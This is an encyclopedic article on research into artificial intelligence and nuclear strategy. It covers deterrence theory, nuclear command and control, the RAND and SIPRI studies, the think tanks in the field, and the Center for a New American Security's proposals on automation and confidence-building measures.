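# Research on artificial intelligence and nuclear strategy, and the role of the Center for a New American Security

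## Nuclear deterrence and the kinds of AI at issue

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear strategy is a branch of security studies that examines how AI could make nuclear war more or less likely. Scholars and think tanks have developed it since about 2017. They often call its subject the AI–nuclear nexus, meaning all the ways AI affects nuclear forces, decisions or risks. Staff and affiliates of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote some of the early papers and a widely cited 2025 report. Much of the field's reasoning rests on ideas that American strategists worked out in the 1950s about why two nuclear-armed rivals might, or might not, attack each other.

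### Retaliation and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would find unacceptable. For example, two hostile states, Arden and Belmar, might each have ten missiles in fixed underground silos. If Arden destroyed a city in Belmar, Belmar could destroy one in Arden, which gives both states a reason not to attack the other's cities. But if Arden instead fired at Belmar's silos and destroyed all ten, Belmar would have nothing left to retaliate with. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, counterforce. Belmar therefore needs second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

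Counting a state's missiles does not show whether it could retaliate after a first strike. Suppose two states, Arden and Belmar, each have ten missiles in separate silos, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead and Arden fires one at each of Belmar's silos, Arden uses all ten of its missiles and can expect to destroy only five. If each of Arden's missiles instead carries three warheads that can hit separate targets, Arden can aim three at each silo. Each silo then has a one in eight chance of surviving, and Belmar can expect to have about one missile left. Both states still start with ten missiles, but Belmar's threat to retaliate is now much weaker.

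*Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013), a collection of essays, traces the choice between targeting cities and targeting nuclear forces back to two books from 1946. Bernard Brodie argued that atomic bombs mainly threatened cities, and that the ability to retaliate in kind would prevent war. William Borden expected a "war-between-the-bases", in which a well-planned surprise attack on the enemy's nuclear forces could be decisive and attacks on cities could wait.

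In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that nuclear retaliation was not assured, although by the late 1950s many Western commentators took it for granted. One journalist had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States only ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that a bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving such an attack, even at a separate base and in an extremely strong shelter. To deter, he wrote, a state needs "a capability to strike second", and he listed six hurdles to achieving one. The state must be able to run its force safely and affordably in peacetime. The force must survive the attack. Leaders must then decide to retaliate and communicate that decision, and the weapons must reach enemy territory, get through the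 defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Most arguments about AI and nuclear deterrence concern the force's survival and the decision to retaliate.

The superpowers protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening their silos and by making other weapons mobile or hard to find, as on submarines. A state that still doubts its missiles would survive can adopt launch on warning, which means firing after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. If Belmar adopts this posture, Arden's warheads will fall on empty silos. But, as Pollack (2017) notes, a false warning could then start a nuclear war, and a Soviet early-warning system did produce a false alarm in 1983. Launch on warning also leaves very little time for a decision. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024)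 on command of nuclear forces estimates that, after the time needed for mechanical and administrative steps, an American president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

### Strategic stability

Two states that both prefer peace can still end up at war if their missiles are vulnerable. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) explained how in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which begins with a homeowner and a burglar who meet with guns drawn. Both might prefer that the burglar simply leave, yet each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Similarly, if Arden and Belmar both have vulnerable missiles, Arden would gain a little by striking first in a crisis. Belmar knows this, so it has a reason to strike before Arden does. Arden can work that out, which gives it a stronger reason to strike. A temptation too small to cause a war by itself can grow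 until one side acts on it. Secure second-strike forces stop this spiral, because when a state gains nothing by striking first, its rival has no need to strike before it does.

In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling recalled that the word "stability" came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance. Writers have since broadened "strategic stability", in some cases to cover peaceful relations in general. In its traditional and narrowest sense, the term means that nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up their forces (arms race stability).

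In his chapter in the same volume, James Acton narrows the definition further by counting only the incentives that come from fear of the other side's first strike. He treats the two kinds of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its forces may fire them within minutes, disperse them within hours, or build more over years. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases, and then dispersed aircraft from them, after two Soviet missile submarines came dangerously close to the East Coast. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he feared that the Americans would exploit their nuclear advantage.

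A change can help crisis stability but harm arms race stability. Schelling (1980) illustrates this with arithmetic in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960. Each missile again has an even chance of destroying one of the enemy's, and a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter. If it owns 200 missiles, the enemy must fire about 200 to reduce them to 100. If it owns 400, the enemy must destroy three-quarters of them, which takes about 800. If it owns 800, the enemy must fire about 2,400.

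If Arden and Belmar each hold 200 missiles and Arden builds another 200, Arden is safe, because Belmar would have to fire 800 missiles to disarm it and has only 200. But Arden can now fire 200 at Belmar and keep 200 in reserve, so Belmar has a strong reason to build more too, and an arms race begins. Once both have 400, neither can come close to disarming the other, and a crisis between them is less dangerous than when each had 200. A treaty freezing both at 200 would have prevented the arms race but left each side close to being able to disarm the other.

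States also want things other than stability in this sense. Some American strategists argue that an adversary who fears a disarming strike will behave more cautiously, and that this justifies some extra pressure on the adversary to fire early. Schelling himself argued on both sides. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on his work, describes a memo he sent to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, recommending planning for nuclear strikes as signals of resolve. Other critics object that the concept leaves out the political causes of war. Acton replies that nobody offered it as a full theory of war. If politics has already brought two states to the brink, it matters whether either feels that it must fire because the other might. Calling a use of AI "destabilising" means only that it would add to that pressure.

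### From sensor to launch order

An order to retaliate is useless unless it reaches the missiles. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The United States has some 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the subject. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades without an overall design. It has to meet the conflicting requirements that a president's order always gets through and that no weapon ever goes off without one.

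In a missile attack on the United States, satellites would detect the heat of the launches within minutes. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track the missiles in mid-flight. A central assessment system combines data from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault that causes an error in one is less likely to affect the other.

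If the warning appears real, the president joins an emergency conference where the defence secretary and military advisers present the assessment and the possible responses. The president alone chooses among them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains. To order a launch, the president gives identifying codes from a card known as the "biscuit" and passes the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. According to Brookings (2020), the defence secretary or another official generally verifies that the order came from the president, and Strategic Command then sends it to the crews.

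The order travels as an Emergency Action Message, which specifies the targets, the number of warheads and the time of launch. It also contains codes that the crews check against those in their safes. After that, land-based missile crews can launch in 60 seconds and submarine crews in 12 minutes, according to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, an online explainer. Airborne command posts stand ready in case an attack destroys the command centres on the ground.

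Nuclear command and control (NC2), a narrower term, means the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, whereas NC3 is the apparatus for exercising it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. Usage is looser than the doctrine, since Shanahan lists the five functions the Pentagon recognises (monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them) under NC2, while Cortino and Murphy list them under NC3. The distinction matters for AI because a program that cleans up radar data alters NC3 without changing the president's authority, while a program that selected the response would take over part of NC2.

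### Automation, machine learning and the tasks they could serve

"AI" covers several technologies, none of which is a weapon in itself. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology whose effects come through the other things it enables.

The oldest kind is rule-based automation. Programmers specify the conditions and responses, and the same input always yields the same output, so engineers can check in advance what the system will do and trace errors afterwards. Rule-based automation has been part of nuclear operations since early in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the American air-defence network SAGE used one of the first computer networks to link warning systems with the centres that controlled interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles. Missile-warning systems use rules to identify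 a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. The American message system delivers the launch order automatically once a person activates it. The Soviet Perimeter system, by most accounts, could also transfer launch authority if the high command did not respond. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) stresses that these older systems did not use machine learning.

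A machine learning algorithm extracts patterns from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It then applies those patterns to new cases, often with an estimate of confidence. Deep learning does this with many layers of simple computing units, and it made computers much better at recognising images, sounds and speech. Such a system can find patterns that no programmer could have specified, but how it reaches its results is hard to inspect, and it depends on the examples it learned from. The need for examples is a problem for missile warning, because no archive of real nuclear attacks exists and designers would have to simulate the data.

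Warning is still an obvious use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) gives the example of Pathfinder, a program that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for the North American air-defence command. Machine learning can also predict when equipment will fail. Computer vision, which applies machine learning to images, can search satellite pictures for mobile missile launchers. This improves the searching state's knowledge but may threaten the second-strike capability of the state that owns the launchers.

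Large language models, a later product of deep learning, learn from text, answer questions in ordinary language, and can act as players or advisers in a simulation. Their most natural use is in decision support, where software sorts information or proposes options for a human who decides. A model might summarise intelligence reports, look for a change of tone in diplomatic messages or draft courses of action. Shanahan worries less about a model inside NC3 than about one outside it, whose summary could be included in a nuclear assessment without anyone involved knowing where it came from.

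Autonomous vehicles move and act without a crew, directed by written rules, machine learning or both. Their two possible nuclear tasks are search, as when drones watch mobile launchers, and delivery of warheads. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, since named Poseidon. The American air force, by contrast, planned for a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber, and the general then in charge of the bomber force cited the plane's nuclear mission as a reason.

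How far AI has already entered NC3 depends partly on which of these technologies count as AI. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. That same month Mishra and Reiner, who count rule-based programs as AI, said it had been an established part of nuclear operations for decades. Definitions explain only part of this disagreement. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it saw opportunities to adopt machine learning in the "nuclear systems architecture" and that it would keep a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Strategic Command was expressing interest, not describing a deployed system, but its statement is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's account of what states intend.

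## How the research field formed and who works in it

A study belongs to the field of AI and nuclear strategy if its conclusions concern nuclear forces, the people who command them, or the risk of nuclear use. Many papers that mention both AI and nuclear weapons do not meet this criterion.

A paper on AI in missile warning clearly belongs to the field. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz considers a military that trusts its warning algorithm enough to reduce or eliminate its watch officers. There might then be nobody in a position to doubt a false alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

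Papers that use nuclear history as a model for governing AI fall outside the field. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), for example, treats nuclear weapons policy as a template for AI arms control, so its conclusions are about AI. Researchers often discuss both subjects at the same event, as at the roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). In a background paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, warns against likening computing power to the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Physics largely determines how much of either material matters, so inspectors can define a significant quantity in advance. This is harder for computing power, because data and training methods also determine what an AI system can do. That warning is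 about regulating AI, but Panda also makes a point that belongs to the field, which is that the vetting of nuclear personnel will have to take account of AI in command systems.

Autonomous conventional weapons are the hardest case to classify. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, noted that much of the writing on military AI followed international talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Those talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons and deal mainly with humanitarian harm in war. A paper on these weapons belongs to the field only if it links them to a nuclear risk. For example, Justin Bronk's chapter in Boulanin's volume considers uncrewed combat aircraft that could defeat the air defences around a nuclear-armed state's most important sites. A state with no conventional means of stopping them might feel pressure to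 use nuclear weapons.

### From accidental war to AI

The fear that machines could help start a nuclear war is much older than the field. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, studied how false warnings and hurried procedures could lead to a war that no leader wanted, and published *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* in 1993. He studied command systems in general, but researchers working on AI and nuclear strategy have taken up many of his questions about warning, time and delegated authority.

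Interest in AI also goes back to the early Cold War. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, recall that in 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon expected work on chess programs to lead to machines that could make simple strategic decisions. The strategist Herman Kahn later imagined a computer that would retaliate automatically, as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy. In the late 1980s an American research project tried to use rule-based AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. In Boulanin's volume, John Borrie adds that both superpowers pursued automation partly to give leaders more time, and that both recognised limits that required human supervision.

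The literature on modern AI and nuclear strategy began in about 2017 and was small at first. Boulanin's 2019 volume lists six notable studies, and *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) lists the same six. Horowitz wrote or co-wrote two of them, one of which CNAS published. The list also includes the RAND study by Geist and Lohn and a study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press about technological change and counterforce in general.

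### The RAND workshops

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. It assumed that world politics is easier to predict than AI, so the 16 participants at the first workshop, in Santa Monica, started with political futures, such as one in which Russia had a clear lead in nuclear arms or one in which Pakistan had used small nuclear weapons to make an Indian invasion force withdraw. They worked out what forces each state would have, then looked for uses of AI that might interest that state.

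At the second workshop, in San Francisco, 19 people, including AI researchers and nuclear weapons specialists, discussed whether AI could find a rival's missile launchers. A group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that it could. But another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, thought states would be able to deceive any such tracking system. In these networks, one neural network is trained to produce fakes that another fails to detect. Fifteen people attended the third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, including some from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. They reached no consensus on these methods of deception, possibly because most of them did not know the technical details.

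Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps:

- **Complacents**, who tended to be technical people, thought that the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI even by 2040. Data would be scarce, and AI would not be able to tell real launchers from decoys.
- **Alarmists** thought that AI could upset the balance, and some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. A few had worked with earlier algorithms of this kind and remembered how inept they were.
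- **Subversionists** stressed that an enemy could hack an AI system, corrupt its training data or feed it misleading inputs. If Belmar can hide its launchers from Arden's AI, Belmar can trust its second-strike capability again. But if Arden believes it can blind Belmar's warning system, Arden may be tempted to strike first.

Geist and Lohn based these camps on conversations, not a poll. They also warn that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have underrepresented the Complacents.

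The study's most influential idea is that AI can be destabilising without working well. Its main example is the hunt for mobile missile launchers. Earlier RAND modelling had shown that even an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is may miss it, because it can move while the weapon is in flight. With a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker would need three of the 475-kiloton warheads carried by American Trident missiles to be confident of destroying one launcher. With cruise missiles fired from close by, one or two warheads would be enough. Better image recognition would not remove this difficulty. But the launcher's owner cannot be sure how good the attacker's system is, and may build more missiles or fire early in a crisis.

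The other example is an AI that advises leaders on escalation. Geist and Lohn thought that people would come to trust such an adviser after seeing it beat humans in military exercises. That trust might be unjustified, since real training data is lacking for advice as well as for warning, and in war an enemy would try to deceive the system. Participants agreed that the greatest danger would come just after AI enabled a new capability, before anyone understood its faults. Later, an AI that made fewer errors than people could be stabilising. Geist and Lohn also considered sharing the algorithm with the rival, so that each side would know what the other would treat as grounds for escalation. They acknowledged that the rival might then act just short of what would trigger escalation, or look for ways to fool the algorithm.

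Geist and Lohn correctly thought that continued AI progress was more plausible than a plateau. They expected the progress to show in games. A program had just beaten the world champion at Go, and they thought it reasonable to expect superhuman play in parts of a military wargame by 2040, which is still 14 years away. They did not foresee general-purpose language models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had such models make the decisions in simulated nuclear crises. Geist and Lohn also warned that everyday successes, such as planning a driving route or answering simple emails, could build unwarranted confidence in AI, and this warning now looks better founded than their story about wargames.

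Some AI researchers at the San Francisco workshop suggested that states might one day control AI through the few factories that make graphics processors, but many other participants were sceptical. By 2026, the Federation of American Scientists was reporting that AI diplomacy often concerned this kind of hardware.

The forecast is weakest on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Geist and Lohn set it aside because, they argued, it would either save or destroy humanity, and nuclear strategy would hardly matter either way. But a state might fear a rival's progress towards superintelligence years before anyone achieved it. The study's reasoning about missile launchers implies that this fear could be destabilising even if mistaken.

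### SIPRI's volumes and later growth

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ran a two-year project on the same subject. Its researchers found the existing literature sparse, often abstract and centred on the West, and they expected the effects of AI to differ between regions. They held workshops in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo and New York, and published volumes of essays on the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia.

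The Euro-Atlantic volume gathers the views of 14 experts, who reached much the same conclusions regardless of nationality. Their main worry was that armed forces would overlook the limits of current AI, which can fail badly when a situation differs slightly from its training. Several thought AI aggravated old nuclear risks more than it created new ones, in which case existing remedies such as lower alert levels would still help.

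For the final report, Boulanin and colleagues examined the eight declared nuclear-armed states one by one. All eight had made AI a priority, but official sources contained little detail about its place in their nuclear forces. The researchers expected states to adopt AI in these forces slowly. If the stronger of two rivals improves its forces with AI, the weaker may lose confidence in its deterrent, but AI may also help the weaker state regain the ability to retaliate, which makes the relationship more stable. The researchers thought it was too early to judge the net effect, and found it hard to imagine AI causing nuclear use without political tension and poor communication.

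In 2023 Oxford University Press published two books on the subject. In *AI and the Bomb*, James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen argued that AI could undermine deterrence by shortening the time for decisions and obscuring how machines reach their conclusions. Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* gave more weight to the ways AI could help states hide and deceive.

The field has grown quickly since 2024. With language models, researchers had something they could test directly, and the subject gained diplomatic weight in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2025) re-examined how military AI could lead to nuclear escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) extended the discussion to the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests leading language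 models on scenarios that range from escalation to arms control.

### The main groups

Most think tanks in the field work by bringing experts together, but they differ in what they worry about. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, more than 60 people from government, industry and research discussed eight kinds of nuclear work that could use AI. They thought using AI in research and development might be less risky, but using it to advise leaders could be extremely dangerous. The resulting report recommends judging each use by the system, the task and the role left to humans, and takes no position on whether AI makes the nuclear domain safer overall.

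The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, takes a less common view. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts and focused on what an enemy could do with commercial technology. An enemy could use phone data and AI to identify people who work with nuclear weapons, then deceive or blackmail them through private messages. The report therefore treats a human in the loop as necessary but perhaps insufficient, since a person who receives false information may approve the wrong action.

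The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, holds debates and trains young specialists through its Project on Nuclear Issues. One of its collections, *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), includes a paper by Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student in robotics. Fishberg explains that engineers can now prove that certain kinds of AI will never fail under standard operating conditions. He proposes extending the taboo on nuclear weapons to AI that nobody can verify this way.

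The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, focuses more on NC3 systems themselves, examining warning, decision support and targeting as separate subsystems. It also works on crisis communications between governments. The European Leadership Network, based in London, pays more attention to diplomacy. In 2023 it published Alice Saltini's study of how the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty approach AI in NC3. CNAS writes mainly for American policymakers.

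University researchers more often test specific claims. Horowitz, at the University of Pennsylvania, combines theory with surveys. At Stanford, Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and others have compared human experts with language models in the same wargame. Payne's simulations at King's College London use only language models, and Johnson's work at Aberdeen is mainly theoretical.

Many of these people have worked together or for one another's institutions. Horowitz contributed to both SIPRI's first volume and the CNAS report. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative also wrote for SIPRI and later advised on the initiative's 2025 report. Saltini co-wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 guide to NC3. When reports agree, it may be partly because the same experts worked on them.

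### Who pays

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded the SIPRI project. RAND paid for the 2017 workshops with gifts from supporters and its own operating income. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's report credits the Hess Foundation and two couples. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) lists other funders of research on AI and nuclear war, including the US Departments of Defense and Energy, the MacArthur and Smith Richardson foundations, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the AI company Anthropic.

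The commentary argues that film-like stories of machines launching missiles draw grants and attention away from likelier dangers, which it lists as arms races, miscalculation and weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. It shows that money is available for the dramatic scenario, but it does not trace any particular research question to a funder's wishes. The SIPRI and RAND studies also count against the strongest form of the charge, since both explicitly dismissed the Hollywood scenario and concentrated on more ordinary failures.

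Funding may influence which questions researchers ask more than the answers they reach. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable and was a partner in it. One of the event's two themes was what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age, which fits the funder's interests but isn't a question about nuclear risk. The report's advice on using AI in nuclear forces, however, was undramatic: start with tasks such as maintenance and logistics, where failures are easier to manage. Government and company money could make researchers more cautious, because defence departments control much of the information they need and Anthropic sells the kind of model that some of them test. None of these studies shows that this has happened.

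### Working without direct evidence

The field's main handicap is that there is almost no public evidence of AI being used in nuclear systems, because states keep the details secret and adoption is at an early stage. Horowitz writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how better algorithms will affect nuclear stability. Researchers therefore have to approach the question indirectly. For example, AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved AI for nuclear decisions. This is some evidence that China is not pursuing the idea, but a state that was doing so might well keep it out of published requests.

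Theory can show what would follow from a set of assumptions. For example, an algorithm that recognises a missile launch sooner gives a leader more time to think, but it could also lead its operators to trust a false alarm. Both arguments are sound, and logic alone cannot establish which effect would be larger. Theory is most useful when it identifies what the answer depends on, such as how confident a state already is in its second-strike capability.

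Historical cases show how people have behaved when the danger was real. An officer overruled a machine during the 1983 false alarm, but one case cannot show how often officers would do so. In the CSIS collection, Philipp Rombach argues that scholars return too often to the same few stories, and he worries that readers come to mistake a vivid comparison for proof. He examines four of these stories: the 1983 alarm, the Soviet Perimeter system, the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and the film *WarGames*, in which a computer nearly starts a nuclear war. Horowitz's essay uses all but the film.

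Rombach does give an example of a story that helped. After seeing *WarGames* in 1983, President Reagan asked his top military adviser whether someone could really break into American command computers. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought, and in 1984 the administration issued a directive on computer security. The film was useful because its technology closely matched that of the time, but it is a poorer guide to today's computers.

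Expert workshops and interviews can bring in unpublished knowledge and show where specialists disagree, but they are weaker evidence of who is right. In San Francisco, RAND's two groups gave opposite answers about tracking missile launchers, apparently because of who was in each group. Shaw and colleagues avoid overclaiming by presenting their interviews as a range of views rather than a consensus.

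A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups of people versions of a scenario that differ in one detail, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to that detail. According to *AI Arms and Influence*, experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz suggests that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans have less control over whether to carry it out. This is good evidence of how the participants judged such threats but weaker evidence of how presidents would, since presidents would have advisers and secret intelligence, and their own country would be at stake.

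Simulations follow a whole crisis, in which each move affects the next. When language models are the players, researchers can repeat the same crisis many times and see exactly what each model does. The results show how the models behave in those scenarios, but not what a state would do. AI Frontiers objects that these studies assume a leader who has handed the decision to a machine or would follow its advice, and considers both very unlikely. This is a strong objection to headlines that treat the results as forecasts of war. It is a weaker objection to using simulations to check a model that might one day advise an officer, because a model could influence a decision without having the authority to make it. Wargames that put human experts through the same scenario are more informative, because they show whether a model is more aggressive than the people it would advise.

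## The Center for a New American Security's work on AI and nuclear weapons

CNAS studies defence and foreign policy and makes recommendations to the US government. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, two former Pentagon officials, founded it in 2007. Its programmes cover technology, defence, the Indo-Pacific, transatlantic security and other subjects. Several have produced work on AI and nuclear weapons, often with outside academics. The most frequent author is Paul Scharre, now CNAS's executive vice president, who co-wrote papers on the subject in 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2026.

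### Insecure arsenals and uncrewed nuclear weapons

In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) divided the subject into three areas: warning and command systems, uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and autonomous conventional weapons that could upset a nuclear rivalry. Only Scharre was then on CNAS's staff, though Alexander Velez-Green, a defence analyst, had written a CNAS report on Russian ideas about pre-emptive attack. They used "autonomous systems" mostly to mean rule-based ones. They thought deep learning was too easy to fool to be suitable for nuclear operations, and that cautious government agencies would be slow to use it there.

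The paper's main claim is that a state will accept riskier automation the more it fears for its second-strike capability. A state with submarines that its rival cannot find gains little from a faster but less reliable warning system. A state that expects to lose its leaders and most of its missiles in a first strike may think the same system worth the danger. The paper's best examples are the Soviet Perimeter system and Russia's Poseidon underwater vehicle. Because both come from one country, they illustrate the claim but provide only a limited test of it. Horowitz later developed the idea into a fuller theory.

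Uncrewed aircraft could appeal to a state like Belmar because they can stay in the air for long periods, and an enemy cannot destroy them on the ground while they are flying. The longest missions by crews of the American B-2 bomber lasted about 40 hours, whereas uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80 hours and could stay up for several days with refuelling.

A nuclear-armed drone on patrol is more dangerous than a missile in a silo. A leader who launches a missile has decided to use a nuclear weapon, but one who sends out an armed drone may not have, and must then rely on a radio link and onboard software to keep control of the warhead. Such links can fail, as the United States found in 2011, when one of its stealth drones came down in Iran. Cutting the link would remove one way for a hacker to get in, but nobody could then call the drone back.

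Horowitz and colleagues also point out that Poseidon is slow. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the strait between Greenland and Iceland, 57 hours from the Barents Sea, and more than ten hours even from near Bermuda. Russia could be negotiating an end to a war while one of its nuclear weapons was still on its way. Poseidon would also add little to Russia's ability to retaliate, because it can reach only targets on or near the coast. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own targets.

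They doubted that AI would soon make a disarming strike possible, since the attacker would have to find and destroy every launcher and submarine at almost the same time. But like Geist and Lohn, they thought a state might raise its alert level or give field commanders authority to launch simply because it believed its forces had become vulnerable.

One argument in the Center's work concerns threats that leaders cannot back down from. A state could announce, for example, that any attack on its air defences will automatically trigger a nuclear response. Herman Kahn compared this kind of threat to a game in which two drivers race towards each other and one tears out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. This works only if the other driver sees it happen. A rival cannot see the software that automates a nuclear response, so a state that cannot prove it has automated its response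 gives up its own flexibility without deterring its rival.

### Confidence-building measures

The same difficulty affects attempts to make AI safer by agreement. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre suggested that rival states use confidence-building measures to avoid a war that neither wants. These are steps short of arms control, such as notification or information exchange. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one such measure, a hotline between their leaders.

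Horowitz had already been developing the idea with others. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) made the general case for it in September 2020 in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Horowitz and Kahn (2021) proposed it to the incoming American administration in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, published on 12 January 2021, the same day as the CNAS report.

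The CNAS report discusses about a dozen possible measures and the drawbacks of each. Some require little, such as meetings between academics from rival countries or shared civilian research on AI safety. Others concern testing. A military that expects its rival to field a new system first may cut its own tests short, and the rival may do the same for the same reason. States could agree on common testing standards, or publish how they test military AI without revealing what the systems can do. The drawback is that better testing also produces better weapons. If one state helps a rival test its drones properly, the drones will have fewer accidents but will also be harder to defeat in a war. Horowitz and Scharre leave each state to judge whether it worries more about accidents or about stronger rival weapons.

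#### An autonomous incidents agreement

Their most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between the two countries' ships, gave the ships ways to signal what they were doing, and had the two sides meet regularly to discuss problems. The new agreement would cover autonomous ships and aircraft. States would agree on how these should operate near one another's forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and keep a channel open between their militaries, perhaps a hotline, to resolve incidents as they happened.

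The case for such rules starts with the fact that software follows instructions literally. A ship's captain can interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and ignore part of it if the situation changes, but an autonomous boat will do what its program specifies, even in situations its programmers never imagined. If it opens fire, the other side cannot tell whether a commander intended it to. Governments faced a similar problem in the age of sail, when captains spent months out of contact. European states developed prize law, which set out which ships a captain could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how to treat a captured crew.

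Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are those a state would harm itself by breaking. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then shoot, for example, teach the enemy to refuse real surrenders. A comparable rule for autonomous vehicles would be to fire only when fired upon. If Arden and Belmar both programmed their boats this way, neither side's boats would shoot first, and each side would know that attacking a boat would draw return fire. Arden could even announce the rule on its own and suggest that others follow it, much as a driver might announce that he will keep to the right.

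#### Why autonomy is hard to verify

A treaty that limited how autonomous a weapon could be would be very hard to verify. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo, but not how much of a boat's control is automated. If a country had two identical patrol boats, one steered by an officer on shore and the other by software, another country could not tell them apart by looking. The owner could also switch the first boat to software control overnight with an update.

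The incidents agreement partly avoids this problem because it governs what a vehicle does. If the rule is to stay 500 metres away from other ships, Belmar can measure the distance without seeing any code. But good behaviour on ordinary patrols is limited evidence of what the software would do in a crisis, when it may meet new conditions. If a boat breaks the rule, Belmar still won't know whether somebody ordered it to.

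States could also mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. Militaries already send similar signals, as when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. The other pilot can believe that signal because the missiles are really there. A painted stripe is much weaker evidence, because Arden might paint one on a remotely controlled boat to make Belmar think the boat was bound to fire back. Even an accurate mark could mislead, since some people have misunderstood automated systems they were operating themselves, and a foreign crew would know far less. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal the other side trusts but misreads could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

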